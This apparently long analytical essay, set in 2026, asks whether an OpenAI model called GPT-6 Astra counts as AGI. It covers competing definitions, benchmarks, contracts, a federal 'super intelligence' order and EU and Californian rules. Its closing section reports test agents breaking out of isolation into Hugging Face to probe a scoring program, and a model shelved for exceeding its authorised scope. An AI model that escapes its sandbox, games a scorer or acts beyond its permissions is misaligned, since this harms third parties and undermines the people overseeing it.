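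Joscha Bach objects that current models are inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than they do, be more compact than a person, and answer a simple query without vast computing power. Evidence against his objection is that Astra, in OpenAI's preferred setup, learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. Bach could respond that the move count leaves out everything Astra absorbed in training. Astra's defenders might then compare that training with evolution, which also needed an enormous amount of trial and error before any child could learn a game in eight minutes. That comparison may explain why Astra needed so much training, but Chollet's definition takes into account what a system starts with, so the training still counts.

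Energy gives Bach more support. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one attempted game would cost about 0.067 cents, while Astra's cheapest run in its main results cost around $315 a game, over 400,000 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the difference in energy use, because the price of the run also covers chips, buildings and profit. But few definitions of AGI mention energy, and an employer would care only about the total cost.

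The third missing quality is originality. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd argument against AGI, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, and a machine that could do everything he does would be far beyond the average adult. His remark covers only the tasks he has tried, but if the standard is human-level ability, a lack of inspired ideas would disqualify most people too. Someone who agrees with him could require only everyday originality, such as seeing that a report nobody asked for would be useful, which is a fairer standard but harder to test.

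Of the three, the problem of learning after training weakens the claim most. The book that popularised the term AGI already required a system to learn to solve problems unknown to its creators, and an employer would soon dismiss a worker who never improved. Marcus also doubts Astra's reliability more broadly. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a program can verify the answer.

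### Jagged performance

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was predicting jaggedness, where a system does better than experts on some tasks and worse than ordinary people on others.

Earlier in 2026, Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had come, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to be "jagged", but with a minimum level of ability that would let it do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. On that view, whether a system is AGI depends much more on its worst results on ordinary work than on its best results.

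In November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, looked for weaknesses in another model, Claude Fable 5.2, by giving it a series of large assignments with very short instructions. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

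In the first, Fable had to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable worked out how to control the lights and joystick from the keyboard's existing software, and produced six playable games on its first try.

Mollick then told Fable to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about towns' planned parks and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan, but he stopped the experiment before launch, partly because he feared that customers would get poor value for their money.

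Mollick also asked Fable for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the course and built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But its first version was a joyless fifteen-week syllabus with tests, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable noticed none of them before Mollick pointed them out.

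For the last of these, Fable chose an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and wrote a paper on it. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked Fable to register its methods before it saw any results, but it kept the plans within the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

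Mollick calls this "Jagged AGI", meaning "almost" AGI. The verdict is slightly generous by his own definition, which requires comparison with experts, because he compares two of the results with students' work. He also chose the tasks himself, and no human did the same assignments for comparison. The trials still help show what kind of failure remains. Fable's sentences were accurate and its code worked, but it misjudged what a reader would enjoy, what to leave out and whether it had done what he asked. Mollick admits that some of this may be due to a difference in taste or his own vague instructions.

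People have uneven abilities too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at tax returns, but an employer can usually guess a person's weak points from their training, and the person knows most of them. When a jagged system succeeds at a hard task, that is poor evidence that it will succeed at an easy one. Nobody who saw Fable take apart the keyboard's software would have guessed that it couldn't shorten a paper. An assessor therefore has to test easy tasks as well as impressive ones. Few benchmarks do this, because a test that every competent adult passes doesn't seem worth building.

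### Older tests and the ten-task bet

To assess the claim, the AGI Society collected tests that researchers had proposed and looked for Astra's result on each. Its comparison, published on 10 September, starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It also covers the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

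Astra has strong results on many recent benchmarks, but the Society found no direct results for it on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the table lists only "prior GPT evidence". Not all of these gaps should count against Astra. It has no body and so cannot make coffee, but a definition limited to cognitive work would not require that. The lack of an employment test result matters more, because such a test is close to the charter's own standard.

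One entry in the comparison has a clear pass mark. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former leader of policy research at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027. Success at eight would count as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Among the hardest are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel.

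Marcus put the list forward in reply to Huang, whose post he called an attempt at a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that, by his count, Astra meets one or two of the criteria. The list has the advantage of long predating Astra, but Marcus has a stake in the bet and should not be its only judge. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and it is right about the prizes, since hardly anybody has won a Pulitzer and a Nobel. It would be very hard to deny that a system that managed eight of the ten tasks was AGI, though one that managed only three might still equal most people.

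Forrester reached the opposite verdict, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and expects it to arrive in four stages. Astra meets the first stage, "competent", because it wrote its own software libraries during ARC Prize's games and improved within a session, though Forrester calls its collaboration thin. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but they are very easy to satisfy. A first-stage system needs to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, so a well-made invoice agent that wrote its own scripts and asked sensible questions might pass.

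### A verdict for each definition

In the table, "not tested" means that the results OpenAI and ARC Prize published at Astra's launch do not include the measurement the definition requires. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has no row because it has no pass mark.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence for Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | It attempts almost anything a person can put into words | Nothing, but models from 2023 also qualify | Met |
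| "Competent" first stage (Forrester) | It builds tools and learns within a session | Learning that lasts, dependable collaboration | Met, barely |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | It did acceptable work on 20.8% of freelance projects and scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows | Better results than people across most paid work | Not met |
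| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | One or two, by Marcus's count | At least six more, and a neutral judge | Not met |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | High scores on many benchmarks | Any statement of which humans and which tasks | Not tested |
| "Competent" AGI on DeepMind's grid (Morris and colleagues) | Strong results in mathematics, programming and computer use | A comparison with the median skilled adult on an agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
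| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Strong results in some of the ten | Grades in all ten, above all in long-term memory storage | Not tested |
| Above the human median in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | It learned new games in fewer moves than the median tester | The same tasks for Astra and a representative sample of adults, in every faculty | Not tested |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, with OpenAI's preferred harness | Skills outside one family of games | Met for these games, otherwise not tested |

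Astra clearly meets only the two least demanding definitions. Earlier systems also meet the first, and Forrester would say Claude Fable meets the second when run in a suitable harness. So neither result is evidence that something new arrived on 3 September.

The charter's row matters most for OpenAI because the charter is the company's own standard. The "not met" verdict could be wrong if the freelance projects, which lean towards visual work, are unusually hard for language models. OpenAI could make that case by publishing Astra's results on GDPval, though even an excellent score would cover only selected digital tasks.

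Four rows are explicitly marked "not tested", so neither a sceptic's "no" nor Huang's "yes" is justified there. People who announce AGI should supply the missing tests. OpenAI can afford to pay a few hundred adults to do the same tasks as its model, and nobody outside the company has better access to the model.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations that describe how fluids flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The timing could easily have led readers to credit Astra with the proof. Independent mathematicians had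 not yet examined the result when the Society wrote.

If the proof holds, it is evidence about what OpenAI can build. Astra's part was the formal checking, which is difficult and useful work, and close to one of the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. Brockman's wording makes it easy to credit Astra with another model's work. Business Today reports that when he shared Huang's post, he again left open which of three models had begun the AGI era. Readers could then combine the mathematics of one model, the game scores of another and the office work of a third into a system that nobody has built. Nor should another model's weaknesses be counted against Astra. In Mollick's trials, Fable's 182-page paper isn't evidence of whether Astra can edit.

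The other mistake is to change the definition once the result is known. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," then added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). He also conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. Six months later he announced that AGI had arrived with Astra. AGI could not have arrived in September if it had already been achieved in March, so he must have been using two definitions, and he stated neither in his post.

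Critics can do this too. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving from the ten mental abilities, a definition he helped to write, to the harder list in his bet. Marcus didn't invent a new standard to exclude Astra, since both lists predate it, but he chose which one to apply after seeing the model. ARC Prize had predicted that the number of moves would remain a dividing line between people and machines, and Astra crossed it. The foundation has a better defence, because it said at the benchmark's launch that full marks would not prove AGI, though its defence would be stronger if it also said what would.

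Definitions also change by accident when people repeat them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, writes that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can perform "all" economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The word in OpenAI's charter is "most". A system that was worse than people at two-fifths of the work could therefore qualify under the charter's definition but not under Forlini's version, which excludes a system that is worse at any of it.

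Anyone who says that AGI has arrived should be able to name the most recent system that was not AGI and the result that separates the two. The natural comparison for Astra is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The two differ most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games. Astra's like-for-like score there was eight times Sol's. Someone who thinks this kind of learning is central to general intelligence can reasonably draw the line between Sol and Astra. But someone who cares about office work would have to explain why a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on computer workflows marks the change from automation to AGI.

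## Contracts and government orders that use the label

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract, so for several years the definition of AGI could have decided which company kept billions of dollars. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and held rights to its technology. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone used to decide whether it had reached AGI, which gave it a possible way to end or change those rights, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the decision lay with OpenAI's board.

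The test the board had to apply is less clear. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the 2023 contract reportedly required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, takes that figure from TechCrunch, which took it from The Information. OpenAI did not mention the figure when it announced new terms in October 2025 and April 2026.

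The two tests could easily give different results. A narrow product can earn enormous profits, while a system that could do every office job might earn little if rivals pushed down the price by selling equally good ones. If the contract's test really was what a system "could" earn, the board would have been judging a forecast, and OpenAI might have declared AGI based on its own sales projections.

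### What AGI would have ended under the 2025 agreement

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 28 October 2025) described a new agreement between the two companies. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last "until Artificial General Intelligence", as would the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's API.

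The research category included models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. It did not include the architecture or trained weights of OpenAI's other models, which Microsoft could go on using. The category could be valuable, because the unreleased model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof may belong to it.

Microsoft's basic licence no longer depended on AGI. The company could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed.

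### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the October terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
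| Cloud services | Azure alone offers OpenAI's API until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |

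OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI cannot end them early. The exclusive rights that would have lasted until AGI have already ended.

The rest is less certain, because the April announcement summarises the amendment in five points and does not use the term AGI. OpenAI did not say that the companies had abolished the panel, or that Microsoft's research rights would now last through 2030 whatever happened. Descriptions of the panel as still in force rely on the October and February texts. They may be correct, but the April announcement does not confirm them.

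Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing in September suggest that no such clause survives. When a reporter asked about AGI, he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. Siegler quotes a passage from The New Stack that links the remark to the Microsoft agreement. A clause letting OpenAI take back its research methods would have benefited the company, so Brockman had no obvious reason to deny that one existed. But he was answering a question at a press briefing and may have been thinking only of the revenue share.

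### How money pulls at a definition

Suppose that under the October terms OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year, an invented figure, until the panel verified AGI. Because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, it would have indirectly borne about $2.7 billion of each year's payment. A year's delay in verification would still have gained Microsoft roughly $7.3 billion, a strong reason to interpret AGI as strictly as possible. OpenAI had a similarly strong reason to interpret it loosely.

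If the contract used the charter's wording, Microsoft could have counted physical labour towards "most" work and OpenAI could have left it out, and both readings would have been honest and defensible. With these figures, the difference could have been worth billions of dollars a year.

An independent panel takes the decision away from the companies, but it still needs a test to apply. OpenAI's October announcement did not give the contractual definition, name the experts, or specify what evidence they would need. If the panel was meant to use the charter's definition, it would have had to commission a comparison of people and machines across most paid work, which nobody has done. A test of $100 billion in profit would have called for expertise in accounting more than in AI.

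As OpenAI described it, the process also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. The process protected Microsoft against a false claim, but it would not have helped anyone who thought OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. OpenAI had little reason to keep quiet, though, while a declaration could save it money.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, told reporters that "personally" he thought the company had reached AGI. Under the October terms, lawyers for both companies would have had to work out whether this personal opinion counted as a declaration. If it did, a panel applying the charter's definition to the published evidence should have refused to verify it.

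Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the April amendment and Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era", and calls this a sequence, not a motive. Because of the amendment, Brockman could not have been trying to end the revenue share, and he could make the claim without anyone at Microsoft demanding proof. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make it, because the company had confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing.

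Both companies' leaders had belittled the term while their contract depended on it. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to the expert panel, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had played down AGI milestones. Altman and Pachocki have since set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will "define what that means" when the time comes. A contract based on that goal would have the same weakness, since OpenAI could choose the test after seeing what its system could do.

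The April amendment replaced AGI with a date and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. Companies that want to tie payments to a system's abilities should agree on a measurement instead of a label. For example, the firm with the invoice agent could promise its supplier a bonus if the agent correctly settles 190 of 200 cases drawn at random from the previous month, as judged by a named auditor. This would be better than a bonus for "human-level" performance, which the two sides might dispute for a year. The supplier could still tune the agent to the firm's usual cases, but neither side could change the pass mark after seeing the score.

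### Super intelligence in federal documents

The US government has attached far fewer consequences to its new label. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide to the order, *What's In A Name?* (2026), adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in those settings.

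The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one because both refer to the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives that people have defined.

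That definition does not depend on how well a system performs or how many kinds of task it can do, so both GPT-6 Astra and the invoice agent with its 500-euro limit are super intelligence under the order. An agency that bought the agent could correctly report that super intelligence was processing its invoices, even if its clerks were better at the job. Readers would learn only that the agency used some form of AI.

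Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that would far surpass people. Croxton (2026) observes in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump is trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A system can now be called "super intelligence" in federal documents even if it is not close to AGI.

For most companies the order changes very little at first. Arnold & Porter point out that it amends no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalties, and that agencies need not revise their existing regulations or contracts. The practical difficulty comes from using two sets of terms. Wiley warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary AI standards, is already updating its communications.

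### Who has to use the new term

Trump has made claims that go beyond his order. In a post on 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but named no penalty. In November he announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory.

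The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains how the SEC might try to require the term. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies that use "AI" in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it on First Amendment free-speech grounds. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that the government can set the wording its employees use in official communications but cannot dictate the words of journalists or companies.

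Investors would also have reason to object. The SEC is supposed to stop companies from misleading them. If a company told shareholders that its ordinary customer-service chatbot was super intelligence, most would be misled, because they would take the words in their everyday sense rather than the legal one.

The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state agencies under his authority to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government used, unless the law required otherwise. In the order, which Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* reproduces, Newsom mocks the new name as a distraction from a failure to deal with the technology's risks. The order creates no enforceable rights. A developer's product might now be called "super intelligence" in a federal call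 for bids and "artificial intelligence" in a Californian one, with no change in the developer's legal duties.

### The definition Congress may receive

Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining super intelligence. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other statutes. These proposals could matter later, but only Congress can enact them. According to Arnold & Porter, the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public. No draft appears to have been published, and it is not publicly clear whether Kratsios met the deadline.

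Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. In Wiley's summary, Kratsios spoke about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. He also described American work on model testing and cybersecurity. These policy aims give little indication of which systems a definition would cover.

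Under the existing definition, developers can easily tell that an agent built on a language model is AI, because it makes decisions that affect an accounts system or a bank balance. The doubtful cases are very simple programs. Lawyers could argue about whether the fixed invoice script makes a decision when it compares two numbers and queues a payment, but the answer would matter to few people.

If Congress changed only the name, all of this would stay the same. If it took the new name literally and required a system to surpass people, it would be unclear whether the most capable systems qualified. The maker of the invoice agent could be fairly sure its product fell outside the definition, but OpenAI could not be sure about Astra, which outdoes people at some tasks and not at others. Unless the law specified the tasks, the comparison group and the harness, a court would have to choose between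 definitions that researchers have failed to reconcile.

A literal definition could also remove ordinary AI from laws that now cover it. Wiley lists the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the legislation behind federal AI research among the laws a change might affect. If Congress narrowed the definition without adjusting these laws, a university team's work on software that reads X-rays might no longer qualify for a programme meant to support AI.

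The current reference to objectives that people have defined might also cause trouble. If Congress kept that phrase and a developer later built a system that chose its own objectives, the developer could argue that the law did not cover the system, although most people would probably want a law on superintelligence to cover it. A regulator could answer that people had set the system's original purpose. The case would then depend on whose goals an agent pursues, a question philosophers have not settled.

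If Congress attached research money or government contracts to the definition, developers would have reason to claim that their systems met it, as OpenAI had under the Microsoft contract. Inspections or liability would instead give them reason to emphasise every task their systems still got wrong.

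## Rules based on capability, compute and autonomy

Lawmakers can regulate powerful AI systems without deciding what AGI is. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) base duties on properties that are easier to check, chiefly the amount of computing used to train a model. OpenAI's safety framework bases its requirements on a model's dangerous capabilities instead.

A hypothetical example shows who has which duties. A Dublin firm with twenty staff sells a coding agent that reads a customer's code, writes and tests changes, and asks a programmer for approval before putting them on the customer's live website. Its model comes from a large American developer, which trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations).

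### What the EU means by "general-purpose"

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't depend on how the model compares with people, so a model can qualify even if it is worse than a median adult at most of those tasks.

Developers can't easily measure "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that number because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) trained on a large amount of data. A common approximation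 for language models is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. With a billion parameters, 10²³ operations correspond to about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training starts. The guidelines also allow exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech passes the numerical test because it uses enough compute and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually general. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

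Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from most of the documentation duties. In the example, these duties fall on the American developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on such duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Dublin firm would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations, which a company of twenty could hardly afford.

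### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the American developer's model took thirty times that many.

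The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not begun. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

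A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, but it has to supply the evidence. The best argument would be that the model is no longer close to the most advanced ones, because the Commission does not treat the required capabilities as a fixed level. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers them a way for the developer to manage a risk that the model still poses.

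The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the category. Its *Recital 111* page lists factors it should weigh, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools the model can use. A developer whose model was trained with only 10²⁴ operations could therefore face the full set of duties if the model were unusually good at working alone and many companies had built agents on it.

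### How agents fit into the EU's rules

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an "AI system", so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls this view preliminary. The Dublin firm is responsible for the system, and its duties depend mainly on what the agent is for and whether it interacts with people.

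Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Dublin firm's agent talks to programmers, so it needs a notice if they might not realise it is an AI. It would not need the notice if it exchanged messages only with other software, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

Much stricter rules will apply from December 2027 to "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list, but it probably would be if the firm sold a version that graded job applicants' programming tests. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on the Commission's draft guidelines for this category, reports that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that having a person in the loop makes no difference. The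 firm also could not avoid the rules by using one agent to mark the tests and another to rank the applicants, because the draft treats linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as one system.

If a customer switched on auto-approval, the agent could change a live website unsupervised, yet none of the firm's duties described here would change. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that regulation goes wrong here because legal definitions conflate how capable a model is with how much an agent built on it can do. A huge model that only writes text has no agency in their sense, while an older, smaller model running in a loop with permission to alter a database has considerable agency.

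That criticism is sound, although the Act does let the Commission consider autonomy and tools when it designates a model. Osmond and Jego go further and deny that autonomy comes in levels. They see it as a switch from a single reply to a continuous loop. But the Dublin firm's agent runs the same loop whether or not a programmer approves its changes, and that approval can prevent a lot of damage.

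### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by its developer (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The American developer has all these duties if its revenue exceeds that threshold, while the Dublin firm has none because it did not train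 the model.

Computing power and revenue determine which developers the rules cover, and autonomy helps determine which risks those developers must manage. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. A billion-dollar theft would not fall into the last category if a person approved every step.

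Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office said at the signing that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they had occurred. This law, too, applies to the model's developer and not to a small firm that builds on the model.

### OpenAI's Critical level

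OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability in particular fields. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it could carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. This test combines capability with autonomy, but a model could meet it without being capable in other fields.

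On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. Axios reported that OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. If the Dublin firm built its agent on the public version of Astra, the agent might refuse a customer's request to test their own defences by attacking them. OpenAI's framework would not apply if the firm used another company's model.

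OpenAI wrote this framework and can change it, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It seems very likely that Astra took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, in which case the threshold OpenAI chose has legal force under California law.

The table sets out the result for the coding agent.

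| Rule | Feature that triggers it | American developer | Dublin firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Generality, normally over 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | None, unless it retrains the model on a huge scale |
| EU, systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed over 10²⁵ operations | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None |
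| EU, transparency | Contact with people | None for the firm's agent | A notice, unless it is obvious that the agent is AI |
| EU, high risk (from December 2027) | Intended purpose | None for the firm's agent | None for ordinary coding, many for grading job applicants |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | None |
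| OpenAI's Critical level | Cyber capability | Safeguards, if the developer is OpenAI | Restricted use of the model |

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. The agents were supposed to be isolated while taking a test of their cyber abilities. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

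The breach came seven weeks before OpenAI's president welcomed the world to the "AGI era". People could see that the agents had harmed another company, Hugging Face, without deciding whether the agents were generally intelligent. A rule that took effect only once AGI arrived would not have helped Hugging Face. The models involved were both broad and capable, though, so the incident doesn't show that a narrow agent would have done the same.

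SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the breach hurt nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, as seems likely, lawyers could dispute whether it qualified.

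The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A coding agent with this fault, when asked to repair a login page, might also alter the payment database to make its tests pass. A benchmark of finished tasks might not reveal this fault, and neither might a count of training operations. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

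The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have also been involved in incidents, how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the office also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies can answer these questions about conduct and control without a definition of AGI.

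### A dangerous narrow agent and a harmless general one

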